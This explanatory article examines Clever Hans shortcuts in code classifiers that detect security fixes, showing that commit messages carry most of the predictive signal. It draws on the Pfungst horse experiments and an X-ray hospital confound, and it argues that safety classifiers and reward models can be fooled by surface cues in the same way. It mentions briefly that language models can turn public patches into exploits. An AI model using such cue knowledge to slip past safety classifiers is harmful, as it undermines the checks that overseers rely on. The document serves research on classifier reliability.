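# Clever Hans shortcuts in code classifiers: commit messages, code changes, and what follows for safety classifiers and reward models

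## Commits, labels and the classifiers trained on them

A Clever Hans predictor, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, is a machine-learning model that gets right answers from a cue in its input rather than from the content its makers want it to judge. Language models trained to pick out code changes that repair security flaws are among the better-measured candidates. Software developers record each change with a short description in ordinary language, and these models do almost as well from the description alone as from the description and code together, but much worse from the code alone. This matters beyond code classifiers because AI developers train safety filters, and the models that grade answers during training, in much the same way.

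### The parts of a commit

Programmers who share a code base keep its history in a version control system such as Git, where each entry is called a commit. *VFDelta* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts a commit's contents into three groups: metadata (who made the change, when, and in which repository), the commit message, and the code change, which may span several files and several places in each.

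Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, print a real example from FFmpeg, an open-source library for audio and video. Its message is a single line: "smoothstreamingenc: Fix a memory leak on errors". The code part of a commit goes by the name of diff. Here it concerns one file, and its core is short:

```
      if (!os->private_str)
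-         return;
+         goto fail;
      ...
+ fail:
      if (ptr != codec->extradata)
          av_free(ptr);
```

A minus sign marks a deleted line, and a plus sign marks an added one. The unmarked lines are context, and Git normally prints three of them on either side of an edit. A header above these lines gives the file name.

A reader learns from the seven-word message which component changed (the one that writes video in the Smooth Streaming format), what was wrong with it (a memory leak, where the program reserves memory and never frees it) and when the problem occurred (on errors). The diff shows the exact edit but not its purpose. Instead of returning, the function now jumps to a point near its end. To see why this fixes a leak, a reader has to reconstruct the steps. The function keeps a pointer, `ptr`, to a block of data about the video. If the video is in the common H.264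 format, an earlier call can redirect `ptr` to a newly reserved block. The function then requests more memory for a text version of the data. When that request failed, the old code returned immediately without freeing the new block, whereas the edited code jumps to the lines that free it. The diff doesn't show the earlier call, which is too far above the edit to fall within the three lines of context.

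Neither part shows whether the leak is a security flaw. That depends on whether an attacker can trigger the error often enough to exhaust the machine's memory, which is determined by code elsewhere in the program. In Loose and colleagues' data, the commit is labeled a security fix.

Most diffs are longer than this one. The median diff in their study is 394 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model splits its input into), and about 36% exceed the 512 tokens that the smaller models accept. The changed lines make up only a modest part of that length, and the rest is headers, context and punctuation.

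### Why people want to find security fixes automatically

A flaw in a shared library affects every program that uses the library until that program updates to the fixed version. The maintainers of these programs often learn of the fix from an advisory, a public notice in a catalogue such as the US National Vulnerability Database. Most advisories have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability.

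Advisories tend to come out after the fix has been released. Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021), in *Open or Sneaky?*, compared the dates of 3,655 advisories with the release dates of the repaired versions across seven families of software packages. In 69.1% of cases the advisory followed the release, by a median of 25 days, ranging from 2 days for .NET packages to 167 for Ruby ones. The fix is public even earlier, because it sits in the open repository for a median of just under four days before the release.

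Other fixes are silent, which in this literature can mean either that the fix's public record gives no hint of a vulnerability or that the fix never receives an advisory. The first kind of silence is often deliberate. Yang and colleagues explain that the usual rules of coordinated disclosure advise developers to keep vulnerability details out of the commit message, so as not to alert attackers early. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries and classed 361 of the fixes (43%) as silent in the first sense. All 832 vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, so the figure leaves out fixes that never receive an advisory, and nobody has a good count of those.

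Attackers can read public repositories too. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that language models can now turn some published fixes into working attacks within hours, which used to take specialists weeks. A bland commit message gives limited protection. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, but a freely available model still picked them out of Firefox's public code.

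Most organisations cannot review every commit by hand. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that, by one count, new CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The commits that fix these flaws are scattered among far more commits that do something else.

### Where the labels come from

To train a classifier, researchers need commits that already carry the right answer. Over the past decade many groups have assembled such collections, and Loose and colleagues merged 20 of them into a pool of more than 180,000 commits. The groups had produced their labels in three main ways:

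- **Matching words in the message.** A script searches commit messages for security terms or CVE numbers and marks the commits in which they occur.
- **Linking public advisories to commits.** Many advisories and bug-tracker entries cite the commit that repaired the flaw, and the collector follows the link.
- **Using tools or other models.** A program-analysis tool or an existing classifier proposes likely fixes on the strength of their code.

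Some groups also checked at least part of the result by hand. For *SPI* (2021), an early classifier with one network for the message and another for the code, researchers reviewed 38,291 commits individually. Every labeling method leaves some errors. Word matching also derives the label from the commit message, which a classifier may later receive as input.

Loose and colleagues compare messages with code using a collection of 88,687 C and C++ commits. Fixes taken from CVE entries and other advisories make up 32% of the collection. The share is far lower in an ordinary repository, which matters a good deal when choosing a score.

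### Fine-tuning a yes/no classifier

Most recent classifiers of this kind start from a pretrained code model, a neural network that has learned general patterns in code and text from many examples. CodeBERT, a small model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), learned from pairs of program code and natural-language text. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples for a narrower task.

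The network converts a commit into a list of numbers that summarises it, and the researchers add a small output layer, the classification head, which turns this summary into a score for "security fix" against "anything else". The training program takes a batch of labelled commits, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this with the next batch. Loose and colleagues run through the training data ten times with their smaller models and keep the version that does best on a separate validation set. With their largest fine-tuned models, of 14 and 80 billion parameters, they make five passes and adjust only a small set of extra parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation that takes less computing. The classifier in their example gave the FFmpeg commit a score of 88% for "security fix".

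The labels are the only guidance the classifier gets in training. They don't indicate that it should judge the code and treat the message as background, so it can learn any pattern in the input that lowers its error. Researchers can, however, choose what the input includes. Yang and colleagues leave out the message, because a developer who follows the disclosure rules will have put nothing useful there, and train on the code before and after the change.

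### How to score a classifier

Because the classifier returns a score, its user has to choose a threshold above which a commit counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fixes and raises more false alarms. Four quantities describe the outcome:

- *Recall* is the share of all security fixes that the classifier flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged commits that really are security fixes.
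- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless commits that the classifier flags by mistake.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here. If one commit in a hundred is a security fix, a program that always answers "harmless" is 99% accurate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, argue that F1 also misleads because it combines misses and false alarms into one number, while harmless cases are so numerous in practice that whether a tool is usable depends on its false alarms. For the related task of finding flawed functions, they proposed a stricter measure, the share of flawed functions a classifier misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. On one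 popular benchmark, they found that CodeBERT reached an F1 of 0.63 but still missed 82% of the flawed functions at that limit. Loose and colleagues adapted the measure to commits as the patch detection score (PD-S), where lower is better.

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 commits, of which 1,000 are security fixes and 99,000 are harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, any classifier it buys will raise 495 false alarms, and someone has to read each flagged commit. The two PD-S values below come from opposite ends of the range that Loose and colleagues report.

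| | PD-S of 0.39 | PD-S of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes found | 610 | 20 |
| Fixes missed | 390 | 980 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Commits to read | 1,105 | 515 |
| Share of flagged commits that are fixes | 55% | 4% |

More than half of the commits a reviewer reads with the better classifier are fixes, compared with about one in 26 with the worse one. Picking 0.5% of the commits at random would have found five fixes, so a PD-S of 0.98 is a little better than chance and of no practical use.

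The same arithmetic shows that F1 depends on the share of fixes in the test set. At the threshold in the table, the better classifier has an F1 of 0.58. On a test set in which 32% of the commits are fixes, as in the collection described above, its F1 rises to 0.75. It still catches the same share of fixes and flags the same share of harmless commits, and its PD-S stays at 0.39.

### How to split the data

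Researchers hold back some commits for testing, because a score means little if the model has already seen them. Loose and colleagues train on 60% of their data, use 20% for validation and test on the remaining 20%. Researchers can divide commits among these sets in several ways.

A *random split* assigns each commit to the training or test set at random. Commits from one project then appear in both sets, so a classifier can score higher on the test set by learning patterns specific to that project.

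A *temporal split* puts older commits in the training set and newer ones in the test set. This resembles real use, where a tool built today has to classify next month's changes.

A *group-stratified split* puts all commits from related projects, such as a project and its forks (independent copies that others develop further), in the same part of the data and keeps the share of fixes roughly equal across the parts. Testing on this split measures how well the classifier does on projects that were not in its training data.

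Random and group-stratified splits differ greatly for this kind of data because a few projects dominate it. In the C and C++ collection, 35 of the 1,341 projects supply three quarters of the commits.

### Safety classifiers and reward models

A safety classifier is a model that labels the prompts, answers or actions of an AI system as harmful or acceptable. Developers commonly build one the same way as a code classifier, by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples that people or other models have labelled. They use its output to block a request, withhold an answer or call in a human reviewer.

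A reward model scores an answer's quality with a number. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. Developers then use its scores to train a second model, which learns to give whatever kind of answer the reward model scores highly.

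## The horse Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

A high score on a test set shows that a classifier gives right answers, but not how it reaches them. Psychologists in Berlin faced the same problem with a horse in 1904, and their experiments are still a good template for testing classifiers.

### A horse that did arithmetic

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907) describes the horse's daily performance. In a courtyard in northern Berlin, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten asked his horse Hans questions, and Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of two fifths and one half, Hans tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also spelled words using a numbered table of letters and gave the weekday of a date. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered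 strangers even when his master was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely.

In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men spent two days looking for a trick. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the university's Psychological Institute. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, but nobody saw a signal. In its report, the commission ruled out deliberate tricks and any unintentional signs of a familiar kind. It took no position on whether Hans could think, though many people thought it had concluded that he could, and it recommended a proper investigation.

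### Taking the cue away

Stumpf began that investigation in October, and his co-worker Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, he showed Hans number cards that no human in the courtyard could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so tiredness or stubbornness could not explain the horse's failures.

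| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. To test whether Hans got it by sight, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

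A test that only partly removes a cue can make a subject that relies on it look skilled, as happened in an earlier attempt with smaller blinders. In 39 of 108 trials the experimenters could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, so Hans seemed not to need his eyes.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. If Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked a question.

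Finally, Pfungst took the horse's place. In the laboratory, he had each of 25 people stand beside him and concentrate on a number or a simple sum while he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary head movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and few noticed it. With practice, he could tap out numbers as high as 96 that the other person was only thinking of. Hans could therefore have given his answers without knowing any arithmetic.

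Counting right answers under ordinary conditions could not have shown whether Hans could add, since a horse that could add and a horse that could read head movements would both have scored well. Without the cue, only the horse that could add would still score well. Removing the cue could not show which movement Hans was following or that it was enough to control his answer, but the false signals did.

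Pfungst also explained how von Osten could have taught Hans the wrong lesson without meaning to. Von Osten had trained Hans for years with wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers, and gave him bread or carrots for correct answers. The pins and words kept changing, but von Osten always moved at the last tap, and Hans earned his reward by stopping when he saw the movement. Like the labels in fine-tuning, the food marked an answer as right without specifying how to find it.

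The experiments show that Hans had not learned arithmetic, but they leave open whether he could have, because his lessons had rewarded him for something easier. Stumpf went further than this evidence allows when he concluded that the failure of such patient teaching supported the old view that horses are incapable of conceptual thought. Similarly, a classifier that fails when researchers hide the commit message might still be able to learn from code. To find out what it could learn, they have to train it on code alone.

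### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the horse's name to machine-learning models, including one that recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the more general term "shortcut", which it defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

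Their simplest example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the other two. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers break the link between shape and position, its accuracy drops to the level of random guessing. The network had learned to use position, whereas people would have used shape. The table compares four rules it might have learned.

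| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

The intended rule is to classify by shape, and the shortcut is to classify by position. A test set from a random split corresponds to the middle column of results and cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

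Which solution counts as "intended" is a human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the feature to learn. Whether a test exposes a shortcut also depends on what the tester changes. Moons in their pictures are smaller than stars, so a network could succeed by counting white pixels. It would pass the test with changed positions but fail one with changed sizes. Similarly, a group-stratified split of commits changes the projects, but developers in every project write messages, so a classifier that relies on messages can still pass. Only a test that changes or removes the messages will expose that reliance.

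Geirhos and colleagues also recommend training a model without access to the intended features and seeing whether it does surprisingly well. This check needs no shifted data. Their examples include a model that answers questions about a film without receiving the film. A good score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that another model with access to the film uses it.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

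Zech, Badgeley and colleagues document a shortcut in medicine in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new images from both and on images from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two institutions it had trained on and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

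The network got much of the higher figure by telling the institutions apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the mixed test set. That rule can't rank patients within a single institution, and there the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

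Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital. This shows only that the cue was available, so to test whether pneumonia models used it, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients and varied how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two institutions.

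| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the gap between the columns is too wide to be chance in both cases where the training hospitals had different pneumonia rates. Like Pfungst's tests with false signals, this experiment varied the cue to see whether the answers changed.

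Zech and colleagues also warn of a cue that testing at another hospital might never reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays with this diagnosis show a tube. A model that relies on tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

### Shortcuts and their neighbours

Research on these failures has many names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that research communities with different terminology share the goal of making models rely on causally relevant features, yet mostly cite work from within their own community. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, try to unify the terminology, and two rows of the table below come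 from their waterbird example. The terms are worth distinguishing because they call for different checks.

| Term | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Does the model do well on familiar data and fail when the cue changes? | A network tells stars from moons by position. |
| Spurious correlation | Does a feature that is irrelevant to the task go along with the label? | Photographs of waterbirds usually show water. |
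| Confounder | Does a third factor influence both the cue and the label? | A bird's build affects where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. |
| Data leakage | Does the input contain the answer, or something derived from it, that users will not have? | An X-ray model also receives the radiologist's report from which its label came. |
| Annotation artefact | Did the people or programs that produced the labelled examples create the pattern? | In one set of written arguments, spotting the word "not" was enough to beat chance. |
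| Overfitting | Does the score already fall on new data from the same source? | A network memorises its training pictures. |

A spurious correlation exists in the data whether or not any model uses it, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on one. A cue can come to predict the label through confounding, leakage or annotation artefacts, and one dataset can contain several of these. Zech and colleagues think Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came partly from sicker patients and partly from its labelling program, which counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The second cause is an annotation artefact. Overfitting is a separate fault and does not explain the X-ray result, because every score there comes from images outside the training set.

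Papers use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. Delzer and Bender call a misleading feature, such as a watermark, a confounder, while Steinmann and colleagues reserve the word for the common cause behind the feature. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) counts direct data leakage as a kind of spurious correlation, which hides a practical difference. Leakage can be fixed by deleting the leaked information, which users would not have had anyway. But the photographs people give a bird classifier will still have backgrounds, so the classifier has to cope with misleading ones.

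Definitions also differ on whether the cue must be irrelevant. For Steinmann and colleagues, a shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, which they define as involving an irrelevant feature. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a counterexample in which a language model has to find a path through a graph, and its shortcut uses relevant features of the graph in the wrong way. Geirhos and colleagues' definition covers this case more easily because it depends on where a rule fails, not on whether the rule uses relevant features.

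*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a more formal version. It divides the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, which together help to predict a target *y*. In terms of probabilities, the condition is:

- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*);
- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*).

Under this formula, the spurious part adds information that the core part lacks, but only in training. The X-rays fit, because an image of the lungs leaves some doubt about the diagnosis and the hospital's pneumonia rate reduces that doubt. The stars and moons do not fit, because shape already determines the answer and position can add nothing. Even Hans does not fit, because an arithmetic problem determines its own answer. The formula therefore describes one important kind of shortcut but is too narrow for a general definition. It does show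 that a feature can be spurious for one use of a model and informative for another.

### From the horse to the commit message

Von Osten knew the answer to his question, and a developer who writes "fix a memory leak" knows what the edit is for, so both the horse and the classifier can rely on the judgement of someone better informed. But von Osten gave his answer away unintentionally, through a movement that thirteen observers missed, whereas the developer writes the message to inform its readers.

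This makes the cue easy to find but its use harder to criticize. People who came to see Hans do arithmetic didn't want him to get the answers by watching people's heads, but a human reviewer would normally read the commit message first, and nobody would call that cheating. Whether a classifier may also use the message depends on what its users need it for.

The developer also has far more control over the cue. When Pfungst told some of his laboratory subjects about their telltale movements, they found the movements very hard to suppress. A developer can leave the security problem out of the commit message, as the usual disclosure rules advise. The cue is then missing from these silent fixes, which users are least likely to learn about in other ways, just as the chest tube is missing in a patient whose collapsed lung hasn't been treated yet. A developer can also write a misleading message,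 much as Pfungst could make Hans tap 20 when the answer was 13.

Some developers fix a flaw without realising that it affects security. They are the closest equivalent to a questioner who doesn't know the answer, because their messages can't reveal that the fix is security-related. Deleting the message from a commit is more like putting blinders on the horse, because the author still knows the answer but the classifier no longer has access to that knowledge.

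The comparison between Hans and a code classifier is weakest in how much information remains after the cue is removed. When nobody else could see the number card, Hans still had everything he needed to read it, so his failure showed that he lacked the skill. A classifier that receives only a diff may lack necessary information as well as skill, as with the FFmpeg leak. A low score on code alone can therefore mean either that the model has not learned to judge code or that the code it received did not contain enough information.

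## Evidence that the commit message carries the prediction

To find out how much each part of a commit predicts, Loose and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each part. They used their collection of 88,687 C and C++ commits and two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and the larger CodeT5-Large (770 million parameters).

### One collection, four inputs

The researchers prepared four versions of every commit: the whole commit, the message alone, the diff with the programmers' comments (notes in ordinary language inside the code), and the diff without them. They trained a new model on each version and tested it on the same version, so the model trained on messages never saw any code. Every input had to fit into 512 tokens, so when a commit was too long, their software first dropped the context lines farthest from an edit.

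They also gave the four inputs to a much cruder classifier. It counts the words in a commit, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and sums the weighted counts into a score. It ignores word order, so it cannot analyze what a piece of code does.

The table gives F1 (higher is better) and then PD-S (lower is better), averaged over three runs.

| Input | CodeBERT, random split | CodeBERT, new projects | CodeT5-Large, random split | CodeT5-Large, new projects | Word counts, random split | Word counts, new projects |
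|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole commit | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Message | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Diff with comments | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.47 / 0.98 |
| Diff without comments | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.47 / 0.98 |

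"New projects" stands for the group-stratified split.

### What each part adds

Adding the commit message to the code improves CodeBERT's predictions much more than adding the code to the message. On random splits, its F1 is 0.64 with the code alone, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.88 with both. Adding the code helps more when CodeBERT may flag at most 0.5% of harmless commits. It then finds about 150 of every 1,000 fixes from the code alone, 530 from the message alone and 610 from both.

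The two scores differ on how much the code contributes because they use different thresholds. F1 is computed from the model's yes-or-no answers. In a test set where 32% of the commits are fixes, a model with precision and recall of 0.88 flags about 5.6% of the harmless commits, eleven times the PD-S limit. At such a lenient threshold, the message is enough to catch most fixes, so the code adds little. Under PD-S, a fix counts as caught only if it scores higher than nearly all harmless commits. A little extra evidence from the diff can then raise a fix with an ambiguous message above the threshold, or lower the score of a harmless commit with an alarming one. CodeT5-Large gains less from the code, with PD-S improving from 0.42 to 0.39, about as much as its message-only score varies between runs.

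A model can use this extra evidence without understanding the code. A diff contains file paths and function names that reveal the project, and some projects in the collection have a much higher share of fixes than others. Recognising the project can therefore improve a model's predictions, much as recognising the hospital helped the X-ray network. This doesn't help on new projects, where adding the code no longer improves the results. CodeBERT finds about 330 of 1,000 fixes from the message and 310 from the whole commit. CodeT5-Large finds 380 from the message and only 180 from the whole commit, so adding the diff seems to make it worse at finding fixes. Each figure comes from three runs, so the size of that last gap is uncertain.

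Both models find between 10 and 30 of 1,000 fixes in new projects when given only the diff. Their F1 scores are around 0.5, but a program that flagged every commit would score 0.48 on this mix of fixes and harmless commits.

On random splits, the word counter reaches an F1 of 0.79 from messages alone, while either neural network reaches 0.65 from code. CodeBERT's pretraining also helps more on messages than on code. CodeBERT beats the word counter by 0.07 on messages and by 0.02 on diffs without comments. Under the strict limit on false alarms, CodeBERT finds 530 of 1,000 fixes from messages, compared with 290 for the word counter.

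Comments make almost no difference, even though they are also written in ordinary language. This makes some sense, because a comment usually explains what the code does, while the commit message explains why somebody changed it.

One result fits the pattern less well. When Loose and colleagues trained CodeBERT on older commits and tested it on newer ones, the message alone matched the whole commit on F1 (0.59 and 0.58) but did worse on PD-S (0.98 and 0.88, where lower is better). With CodeT5-Large, the message alone did better on PD-S than the whole commit (0.87 and 0.92). These numbers are weak evidence because each comes from a single split, and the researchers attribute most of the general drop in performance over time to a changing mix of projects.

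### How far these figures reach

Loose and colleagues gave commit messages to only these two networks and the word counter, and both networks are small by current standards. Larger models predict somewhat better from code, but they were trained on code only. The results therefore don't show whether a large model would depend as heavily on the message if it received the whole commit.

The 512-token limit is a smaller concern. It puts code at a disadvantage, because more than a third of the diffs exceed it while a typical message fits easily. But shortening an 80-billion-parameter model's inputs from 16,384 tokens to 512 hardly changed its scores on diffs.

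The choice of programming language may matter more. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023) gathered 8,946 security fixes from 2,017 repositories for *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*. Commit messages for fixes in C averaged 79 words, compared with 16 in Java and about 19 in PHP and Python. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026), a study of 50,673 messages written between 1999 and 2025, found that informativeness differs significantly between software ecosystems. Commit messages may therefore be most useful in collections of C and C++ commits.

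### Earlier and later ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs without it. Loose and colleagues cite two ablations of commit classifiers from before 2026 as signs that performance comes largely from the message.

Sun and colleagues compared several models and inputs. CodeBERT did best when it received both the message and the code, with an AUC of 0.89.

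The other experiment, in *CompVPD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested on Java projects that were absent from the training data. The test set had about 290 harmless commits for every fix, which is closer to real use than one where a third of the commits are fixes. Removing the message lowered F1 by 19%, compared with 9% for removing the code around the changed lines and 5% for skipping the step that filters out unrelated code. Chen and colleagues never removed the changed lines themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how the message compares with the edit.

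*VFCionX* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier for commit messages with a classifier for code. The paper uses 24,630 commits from the Linux kernel and four other C and C++ projects, and reports how each classifier performs on its own.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Message | 0.753 |
| Message and linked discussions | 0.795 |
| Code | 0.553 |
| Code, after a filter that consults the message | 0.621 |
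| Both classifiers together | 0.815 |

Cui and colleagues' results show the same pattern as Loose and colleagues' table, with most of the performance coming from the message and the code adding about 0.02. Cui and colleagues took their 2,509 fixes from links in the US National Vulnerability Database and did not search messages for security terms, so keyword labelling cannot fully explain why the message predicts better than the code. Their comparison is less even, however, because the message classifier has 1.5 billion parameters and the code classifier is built on the smaller CodeBERT, so some of the gap may come from the models. All five projects also appear in both the training and the test data.

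Cui and colleagues also tried a simple rule that flags any commit whose message contains one of 89 security-related terms. It caught only 16% of the fixes and had an F1 of 0.213, barely above the 0.18 from flagging every commit. The trained message classifier caught 82%, so most of what it uses must lie outside those terms. Some messages describe a crash or an invalid pointer without calling it a security problem, and the classifier can learn that these descriptions often accompany fixes. It might also learn the style of certain developers or components, which this experiment cannot rule out.

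A survey, *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), similarly reports that most messages imply security through their vocabulary without mentioning it explicitly. This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. An earlier study, which *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* set out to replicate, concluded that security messages were too uninformative to support an effective system for triaging patches. But a human reader can learn very little about a flaw from a message that still resembles the messages of other fixes closely enough for a classifier to recognise it.

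### Two cases where the message matters less

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANVUL*, found that GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, identified the relevant changes in security fixes almost as well without the commit message as with it. They prompted the model to help clean up a dataset of fixes, because a fix often changes several functions, only some of them related to the flaw. On function changes that researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4's F1 was 0.822 with the message and 0.812 without it. Hiding the other functions changed in the same commit lowered F1 more, to 0.776.

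This result is consistent with the others because the task is different. All the functions changed in a commit share one message, so the message is little help in telling them apart. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, from the ThingsBoard project, the message describes a fix for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. The commit also corrects a licence notice, adds a test and removes unneeded imports, so knowing that it fixes a flaw isn't enough to identify which change is the fix.

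GPT-4 was also not trained on labelled commits, so it could not learn which messages tend to go with which label. That may matter as much as the task. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six language models, again without fine-tuning, could tell if a commit fixes a vulnerability. One prompt contained only the diff, and another added the message, the source of the record, any CVE number and the category of the flaw.

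A CVE number almost reveals the answer, but the additions raised F1 by only 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.088 for GPT-5, with the other four models in between. Han and colleagues added everything at once, so their figures don't show how much the message contributed. The modest gains do suggest that a strong cue in the input doesn't automatically dominate a model's answers. A fine-tuned classifier, however, has thousands of labelled examples from which to learn how well the cue predicts the label.

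### Whether the full model uses what would be enough

Loose and colleagues conclude that their models classify commits mainly by the message. Their table supports this but does not quite prove it. A model that receives only the message does about as well as one that receives everything, so the message is sufficient, but the model that receives everything may not rely on it. If a fix's message and its edit are equally telling, a model could recognise the fix by either and get the same score.

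Researchers have found the same problem in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on a standard dataset, compared with about a third for always giving the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that the same method also worked on several other datasets.

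A partial-input test like this one tests the data, as did the film questions that a model answered without the film. The 67% result shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the answer, because nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without reading both. The message-only classifiers likewise show that the commit messages in these collections predict the labels well.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that a poor score on partial input does not rule out a shortcut. Its artificial datasets contain a trivial pattern that appears only when a model sees the whole input, so no partial-input test can find it. A commit could contain such a pattern. A bland message and an edit that adds a length check might each be unremarkable, but together they could suggest that a developer is keeping quiet about something. A model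 trained on diffs alone would never learn this, and its poor score would make the code look less useful than it is.

The table shows that models given the whole commit do no better on new projects than models given only the message, so such combinations don't improve these models' performance there.

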